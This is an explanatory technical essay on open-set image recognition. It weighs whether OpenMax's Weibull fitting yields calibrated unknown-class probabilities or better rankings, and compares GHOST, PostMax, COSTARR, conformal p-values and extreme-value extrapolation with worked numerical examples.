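Testing whether a score is a calibrated probability of being unknown requires a stated mix of known and unknown inputs. One groups the inputs by score, for example from 0.6 to 0.7, and compares the average score in each group with the share of inputs that are unknown. A reliability diagram plots these two values against each other, and the points for a calibrated score lie on the diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the two values, weighted by the number of inputs in each group.

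Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi (2022) ran the closest published test in *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration for Open-Set Recognition*. They trained networks on six randomly chosen classes of CIFAR-10 and tested them on all ten, so 40% of the test images came from unknown classes. They did the same with SVHN, a dataset of house-number images, and averaged the results over five runs. For each network, they compared OpenMax with a baseline that rejects inputs when the highest softmax probability is too low.

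They also tried temperature scaling, a standard way to correct overconfidence. It divides all the logits by one number, T, chosen on held-out images from the known classes. The table gives the ECE for each method, where 0 means perfect calibration.

| Data and network | Baseline | OpenMax | Baseline, scaled | OpenMax, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.346 | 0.335 | 0.230 | 0.197 |
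| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 0.357 | 0.369 | 0.269 | 0.268 |
| CIFAR-10, EfficientNet | 0.373 | 0.334 | 0.275 | 0.151 |
| SVHN, ResNet | 0.220 | 0.224 | 0.204 | 0.218 |
| SVHN, DenseNet | 0.229 | 0.231 | 0.178 | 0.209 |
| SVHN, EfficientNet | 0.207 | 0.209 | 0.197 | 0.193 |

Before scaling, OpenMax had a lower calibration error than the baseline in two of the six cases and a slightly higher one in the other four. Lyu and colleagues conclude that OpenMax improves accuracy but does not obviously improve calibration. Its errors of 0.21 to 0.37 are much larger than the ResNet's error of 0.069 on CIFAR-10 when every test class was known, which temperature scaling reduced to 0.011.

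Scaling helped less with unknown classes, and a T chosen on known images need not give the right probability for unknown ones. In the example with logits 10, 4 and 2, dividing the revised logits by T = 2 would lower the unknown output from 0.78 to 0.53, whether or not the input was unknown.

Lyu and colleagues also report the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the true labels, for which lower is better. OpenMax did worse than the baseline in all six cases, before and after scaling. This evidence is weaker because a softmax classifier has no unknown output, so they had to construct one. They calculated its probability by subtracting each known class's probability from one and multiplying the results. If two classes each have a probability of 0.5, the unknown class gets 0.25, and the probabilities add up to 1.25 instead of 1.

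These results are strong evidence that OpenMax's confidences were miscalibrated for this mix of inputs, but they do not separately measure the calibration of its probability for "unknown". The ECE here compares confidence with accuracy for whichever label the system chose, so mistakes between known classes affect it too. It also depends on the share of unknown images, which was 40%. If a network gave every image a confidence of 0.95, classified 95% of known images correctly and assigned every unknown image to a known class, its ECE would be 0.38 with 40% unknowns and 0.038 with 4%.

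Readers can miss this gap in the evidence because "calibration" has more than one meaning. In the title of OpenMax's Algorithm 1, it means fitting the Weibull curves, not checking probabilities against frequencies. *MetaMax* (2022), which extends OpenMax, has "Weibull calibration" in its subtitle but excludes conventional calibration methods from its comparison because they assume that every class is known.

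### Estimating how often new classes appear

Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, say that the unknown-class probabilities of open-set classifiers are often miscalibrated. They point out that researchers design and evaluate these methods mainly by AUC, which does not test calibration. Their main method uses conformal p-values, which compare a new input's score with those of reference data, but they also describe a way to recalibrate existing classifiers.

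Recalibration needs an estimate of π, which they get from the Good–Turing estimator. Biologists use this estimator to find the chance that the next animal caught belongs to a new species. It divides the number of classes that appear exactly once in the training data by the number of training examples. If 2,000 of 10,000 face photographs show people who appear only once, about 20% of new photographs should show someone new.

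Xie and colleagues then adjust the scores as follows:

1. Split the training data at random, 80% to 20%, and fit the open-set classifier to the larger part.
2. Score the examples in the smaller part, and record which of them belong to classes absent from the larger part.
3. Fit a non-decreasing curve that turns each score into the observed frequency of new classes.
4. Rescale the curve so that its average equals the Good–Turing estimate, and cap the result at 0.9.

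This procedure provides both quantities that a model of known distances lacks. The Good–Turing estimate gives the frequency of unknown inputs, and the classes missing from the larger part give examples of how unknown inputs score. Step 2 also uses held-out examples because scores on the fitting data would be biased.

The method assumes that training examples and new inputs are exchangeable, so new classes must appear in use the same way that rare classes appear in the training data. This is plausible for a growing collection of faces but fails for ImageNet, whose designers chose the classes in advance. No ImageNet class has only one example, so the Good–Turing estimate of the probability of a new class is zero, even though a street camera would constantly record objects from other classes. Some methods are tuned by treating some known classes as unknown, and Vignotto and Engelke similarly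 object that these classes need not resemble those that appear later.

For a system like that, engineers have to estimate the share of unknowns from the inputs it receives in use. If they labelled a random sample of 400 recent inputs and found 40 unknown ones, the estimate would be 10%, give or take 3 percentage points. Those 40 inputs would also give a first estimate of how far unknown inputs lie from the class means. Both estimates would become outdated if different unknown classes started to appear.

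## If only the order of the scores counts, what does the Weibull fit add?

A score can be useful without being a probability. If engineers choose the cut-off from data and the system rejects every input that scores above it, only the order of the scores matters. The AUC, which most comparisons in this field report, also depends only on the order. The Weibull fit could therefore still be useful if it orders inputs better than the distances do.

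### The formal guarantee

According to a theorem by Bendale and Boult, OpenMax limits open space risk, the risk of giving a known label to an input far from all training data. Softmax does not limit this risk, because raising one logit always raises that class's probability, however far the activation vector moves from the training data.

The proof uses only the fact that the Weibull curve rises with distance. Any other increasing function would work, such as d/(1 + d) or the distance d itself. If the function passes the cut-off at some finite distance, all inputs below the cut-off lie within a ball around the class mean.

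The guarantee depends much more on the choice of distance. With cosine distance, the accepted region is a cone that extends to infinity, as Bendale and Boult point out in their supplement. Later versions of OpenMax that use pure cosine distance therefore lose the guarantee.

The theorem also has a gap, because its proof treats OpenMax's output as a monotone transformation of the Weibull values, but Algorithm 2 multiplies these values by logits, which can be negative. Suppose all 1,000 logits are close to −100, which puts the activation vector far from every class mean and makes every Weibull value about 1. With α = 10 and the corrected weights, the top logit becomes −10, the second becomes −20, and the unknown class gets −450. OpenMax then accepts the input with a probability above 0.999. A real network may never produce such a vector, but the theorem is supposed to cover the whole space.

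### Ranking within one class

Let F be the Weibull cumulative distribution function fitted for one class. The Weibull density is positive everywhere above its starting point, so F strictly increases with distance there. Among inputs that the network assigns to this class and that lie beyond the starting point, sorting by F therefore gives the same order as sorting by distance.

With ties counted as half, the AUC for a random unknown score S_U and a random known score S_K is

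AUC = P(S_U > S_K) + ½ P(S_U = S_K).

Replacing each distance d with F(d) doesn't change the order of the distances. The ROC curve and its AUC stay the same, because rejecting inputs with F(d) > c is the same as rejecting those with d > F⁻¹(c). This holds for any κ, λ and tail size, and for any other increasing function.

The exception is where the curve is flat, because inputs at different distances then get the same score. This happens in two places:

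- Below the starting point, F is zero. If the curve starts at the edge of the tail, nearly all known inputs tie at zero, along with any unknown inputs that lie as close. Suppose that known distances are exponential with mean 1 and unknown ones exponential with mean 3. The distances alone give an AUC of 0.75, but a curve that starts at 4.17, the edge of the tail in the earlier example, lowers it to 0.62.
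- Far from the mean, a computer rounds F to exactly 1. For the Weibull fitted without a shift in the same example (κ = 4.5), this happens beyond a distance of about 12.5 in standard double precision.

Within one class, then, the Weibull value can lose information about the order but cannot add any.

The shape of the Weibull curve can affect the order of OpenMax's final outputs, because Algorithm 2 combines the Weibull value with the logits and the shape changes how much each counts. Suppose one input has logits 10, 4 and 2 at distance 5, and another has logits 14, 4 and 2 at distance 4.5. Suppose also that OpenMax revises only the top class, without the rank factor, and that the curves fit the exponential example exactly. With a tail size of 20, the unknown class gets a probability of 0.66 for the first input and 0.002 for the second. With a tail size of 100, the probabilities are 0.993 and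 0.9996, so the second input ranks as more likely to be unknown. This reversal comes only from changing the tail size, which contains no information about unknown inputs.

### Ranking across classes

The Weibull fit can improve the order of the scores when a system compares inputs from different classes, because each class gets its own scale. Suppose the distances of known inputs from their class mean are exponentially distributed, averaging 1 in class A, whose inputs are similar, and 4 in class B, whose inputs are more varied. Half of the known inputs belong to each class. Half of the unknown inputs lie at distance 4 from A's mean, and half lie at distance 16 from B's.

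With raw distances, the AUC is 0.90. A cut-off that rejects 5% of known inputs lies at about 9.2, so it rejects 10% of class B but only 0.01% of class A, and it accepts every unknown input near A. The curves 1 − exp(−d) for A and 1 − exp(−d/4) for B put the two classes on the same scale and raise the AUC to 0.98. But dividing each distance by its class's mean distance gives the same order, and therefore the same AUC.

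Bendale and Boult's earlier system could use a single shared threshold with metric learning, which trains the distance measure itself.

A Weibull curve also gives each class its own shape, κ. If y is the distance beyond a curve's starting point, the curves rank inputs by (y/λ)^κ, so differences in κ can change the order. This could help if classes really have different tails, but estimates of κ from twenty distances are noisy. If two classes both have κ = 1.5 but the fits give 1.25 for the first and 1.75 for the second, an input at 2.2λ in the first class scores 0.93, while a nearer input at 2λ in the second scores 0.97.

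A simple scale, such as the mean distance, is easier to estimate than one fitted to the tail. If distances are exponential, the standard error is about 3% of the mean when all 1,300 training images are used, and 22% when only the excesses of the 20 farthest are used. But a typical distance may be a poor guide to the tail if a class contains several different groups.

Bendale and Boult compared OpenMax with a cut-off on the softmax probability, and OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 test images correctly. This result does not show how much the Weibull curves contributed, because OpenMax also adds the distance, the class scales and the revised logits. Bendale and Boult did not test a scaled distance without the curves.

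### GHOST

Terrance Boult, who co-created OpenMax and the extreme value machine, has since worked on a method that doesn't use extreme value theory. *GHOST* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons for the change. Methods based on extremes are sensitive to outliers and mislabelled images because they rely on a small share of the data. Their performance depends heavily on settings that take a lot of effort to tune. They also reduce a high-dimensional feature vector to a single distance.

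GHOST computes the mean μ_d and standard deviation σ_d of every feature d, separately for each class, from the correctly classified training images. For a new input with features φ_d, it uses the values for the predicted class to calculate

s = Σ |φ_d − μ_d| / σ_d,

and the score is γ = z/s, where z is the highest logit. The system rejects inputs with a low γ. There is no tail size to choose.

Unlike a Weibull fit, this can change the order within a class. If one feature has a standard deviation of 1 and another of 10, an input that is off by 5 in the first feature adds 5 to s, while an input that is off by 5 in the second adds only 0.5. Both inputs are at the same Euclidean distance from the mean, so any curve fitted to that distance would give them the same score.

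GHOST stands for "Gaussian Hypothesis Open-Set Technique", but its score does not follow from a Gaussian model. The log-density of independent Gaussian features contains the sum of the squared z-scores, not of their absolute values. Rabinowitz and colleagues tested every feature in every class for normality, using Holm's correction, and 2.8% of the tests rejected it for a vision transformer called MAE-H. They consider this consistent with 95% confidence, but Holm's correction should keep the chance of even one false rejection below 5%. With 1.28 million tests, 2.8% is about 36,000 rejections, so many of the features are clearly not normal. Non-normal features matter less for GHOST than a poor Weibull fit does for a method that reports probabilities, because GHOST needs only a sensible scale for each feature.

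With MAE-H trained on ImageNet, GHOST reached an AUC of 0.91 on NINCO, a set of unknown images that its creators checked individually for ImageNet objects. The highest softmax probability reached 0.83. GHOST's performance also varied less across classes. With the cut-off set to let through 10% of the NINCO images, the share of known images that were accepted and correctly classified had a coefficient of variation across classes (standard deviation divided by mean) of 0.21, compared with 0.45 for softmax.

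GHOST was not always best. On an easier set of unknown images, the nearest-neighbour detector KNN had an AUC of 0.86 and GHOST had 0.84. On the same set with an older network, DenseNet-121, the highest logit alone had an AUC of 0.79, slightly better than GHOST's 0.77.

Rabinowitz and colleagues did not run OpenMax or the extreme value machine. They cite the 2024 *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, which found that both are less effective than some simple baselines. GHOST's results therefore show that a method can do well without a tail fit, but they do not measure the effect of removing the Weibull fit from OpenMax.

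### PostMax and its single curve

PostMax still uses extreme value theory, but it computes its score from a single generalized Pareto distribution (GPD). It fits the GPD to one value from each correctly classified training image, the normalized logit, which is the image's highest logit divided by the length of its feature vector.

Cruz and colleagues justify the GPD with the theorem on exceedances, which requires a threshold that approaches the upper endpoint. But they suggest that the threshold could be the smallest value from a correctly classified training image, and in that case the GPD is fitted to the entire distribution rather than its tail. PostMax needs no tail size only because it does not select a tail, yet Cruz and colleagues count this as an advantage.

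A GPD is also unlikely to fit a whole distribution of logits well. Its density falls throughout if ξ is above −1, is constant if ξ = −1, and rises throughout if ξ is below −1, so it never has a peak in the middle. For a million normally distributed values, the best-fitting GPD with ξ above −1 gives the 5th percentile a score of about 0.43.

None of this affects the ranking, because all classes share the curve. Apart from ties, every cut-off on the GPD score is equivalent to a cut-off on the normalized logit, so the two scores have the same AUC. They also give the same accuracy when engineers choose the cut-off on validation data, as Cruz and colleagues recommend. With the Hiera-H transformer, the AUC rose from 0.79 for the highest logit to 0.87 for PostMax on NINCO, and from 0.80 to 0.95 on OpenImage-O. These gains must come from dividing the logit by the feature length.

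The division helps if unknown images have longer feature vectors than known ones. In one class that Cruz and colleagues examined, known images had an average length of 3.5, while unknown images that the network wrongly assigned to the class averaged between 5.3 and 5.9 across five datasets. In *Supplementary Material*, Cruz, Rabinowitz and colleagues tried three ways of measuring length and found that the choice made no difference. They did not test PostMax without the GPD, although the result would have been predictable.

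### Later results without a tail fit

*COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) uses no extreme value theory and beats PostMax. It combines an input's feature vector with a second vector, in which each feature is multiplied by the classifier's weight for it in the predicted class. It then measures the cosine similarity between the combined vector and the mean for that class, and multiplies the similarity by the highest logit, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The second vector shows which features the classifier used to choose the class, while the first retains features that the classifier ignored but that may look odd in an unknown image.

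The table gives the AUC on NINCO for networks trained on ImageNet. The GHOST results come from its own paper, but the baselines in the two papers agree closely for both networks. ViT-H and MAE-H are the same network.

| Network | Highest logit | Highest softmax probability | PostMax | COSTARR | GHOST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.82 | – |
| ConvNeXtV2-H | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
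| ViT-H | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Hiera-H | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.91 | – |

PostMax did slightly worse than the plain highest logit with ResNet-50, so dividing by feature length does not help every network. Rabinowitz and colleagues argue that unknown images do not have consistently longer or shorter feature vectors than known ones.

One ablation by Rabinowitz and colleagues comes close to OpenMax without the Weibull. It uses only the cosine similarity between an input's feature vector and each class mean, picks the most similar class and applies one cut-off to all classes. They tested it with three networks and four sets of unknown images, measuring how well it classified known images and rejected unknown ones. It matched or beat PostMax in all 12 combinations. Distances from class means can therefore work well without a fitted curve and, at least with cosine similarity, without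 a separate scale for each class.

### Conformal p-values

A system may still need a controlled false-rejection rate, which an order alone does not provide. Conformal p-values provide one by counting held-out images instead of fitting a curve. If a class has n held-out images and a new input lies at distance d from the class mean, its p-value is

p = (1 + number of held-out distances at least as large as d) / (n + 1).

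If four of 50 held-out images are at least as far out as the new input, for example, p = 5/51, or about 10%.

If the new input belongs to the class, the probability that p ≤ α is at most α, for any α between 0 and 1. The proof assumes that the new distance and the held-out distances are exchangeable, so the new one is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1. For p to be at most α, the new distance must be among the ⌊α(n + 1)⌋ largest, which has probability at most α. Ties can only lower this probability. The distances can have any distribution, with or without an extreme value limit.

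The conditions are still substantial:

- Nobody may use the held-out images to train the network or compute the class mean, since this could make their distances too short.
- New inputs must come from the same source as the held-out images and go through the same selection.
- The guarantee is an average over possible held-out sets. Suppose that a system rejects only inputs farther out than all 50 held-out images of a class. Its false-rejection rate averages about 2%, but in about one class in twenty it will be above 5.8%.

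As with any tail probability, turning p into a probability of being unknown would require Bayes' rule and information about the unknown inputs.

Conformal p-values put classes on a common scale without assuming a shape for their tails. They cannot improve the order within a class either, and they produce many ties. With ImageNet's 50 validation images per class, the smallest possible value is 1/51, or about 2%, and every input beyond the farthest validation image gets it. A system can use the distance to break these ties, but it can guarantee a false-rejection rate below 1/51 only by rejecting nothing.

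Pooling all 50,000 validation images, with each distance divided by a typical training distance for its class, lowers this limit to about 0.002%. The guarantee then holds for known inputs as a whole, but some classes may have far more false rejections than others.

### Extrapolation beyond the sample

Suppose a camera system processes a million known images a day. A false-rejection rate of 2% would mean 20,000 false alarms a day, so its operators might want 0.1%. Fifty held-out images per class are too few to set a separate threshold for each class at that rate by counting. More generally, with n calibration examples, ordinary conformal prediction fails for error rates below 1/(n + 1) because it would have to extrapolate beyond the data (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026, *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*).

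The best argument for using extreme value theory here is that it can estimate cut-offs beyond the largest calibration score. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (2025) does this by fitting a generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) to the calibration scores. According to Engelke and colleagues, the prediction intervals reach the intended coverage as the sample grows, under certain assumptions. However, the method loses the exact coverage guarantee for small samples.

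If k of n held-out distances exceed a threshold u, and the GPD fitted to their excesses has shape ξ and scale σ, the distance that a share p of known inputs should exceed is

u + (σ/ξ)·[(k/(np))^ξ − 1],

or u + σ ln(k/(np)) when ξ = 0. The estimate of ξ matters more the farther out one goes. For a rate of 0.1% from the ten largest of 50 distances, k/(np) is 200. The cut-off then lies 5.3σ above the threshold if ξ = 0, but 2.7σ if ξ = −0.3 and 13σ if ξ = 0.3. With ten values, the standard error of ξ is about 0.3, so the data can hardly distinguish between these cut-offs.

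Extrapolation is much more practical with pooled data. A rate of 0.1% needs no extrapolation, since about 50 of the 50,000 validation images lie beyond that cut-off. For a rate of one in a million, engineers could fit the GPD to the largest 750 distances, where the standard error of ξ is about 0.04. If ξ is close to zero, the cut-off is then between about 8σ and 12σ above the threshold, which is still a wide range but narrow enough to be useful.

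Engelke and colleagues caution that where there are no data, any guarantee for such estimates has to come from assumptions. Those of extreme value theory are fairly mild, and most well-known distributions satisfy them, but the fit should use only a small share of the data. Engelke and colleagues also assume that new data come from the same distribution as the training data, even when the focus is on its far tail. In open-set recognition, a GPD can therefore estimate how rarely a known class produces a very large distance, but it cannot describe the unknown classes.

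These estimates are also hard to check. Engelke and colleagues warn that ordinary cross-validation does not work in a region with hardly any data. With 50,000 validation images, engineers could do a partial check. They could fit the GPD to the tail of 1,000 randomly chosen images, estimate the distance that one in 5,000 should exceed, and count how many of the other 49,000 exceed it. The count should be about ten. If it were 40, they would have good reason to distrust a cut-off for one in a million, although a count near ten would not prove that the fit holds that far out.

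OpenMax relies little on extrapolation to reject inputs. The simplified version that revises only the top class starts rejecting inputs at roughly the tenth-largest of 1,300 training distances. Counting distances would locate this point about as well as fitting a curve.
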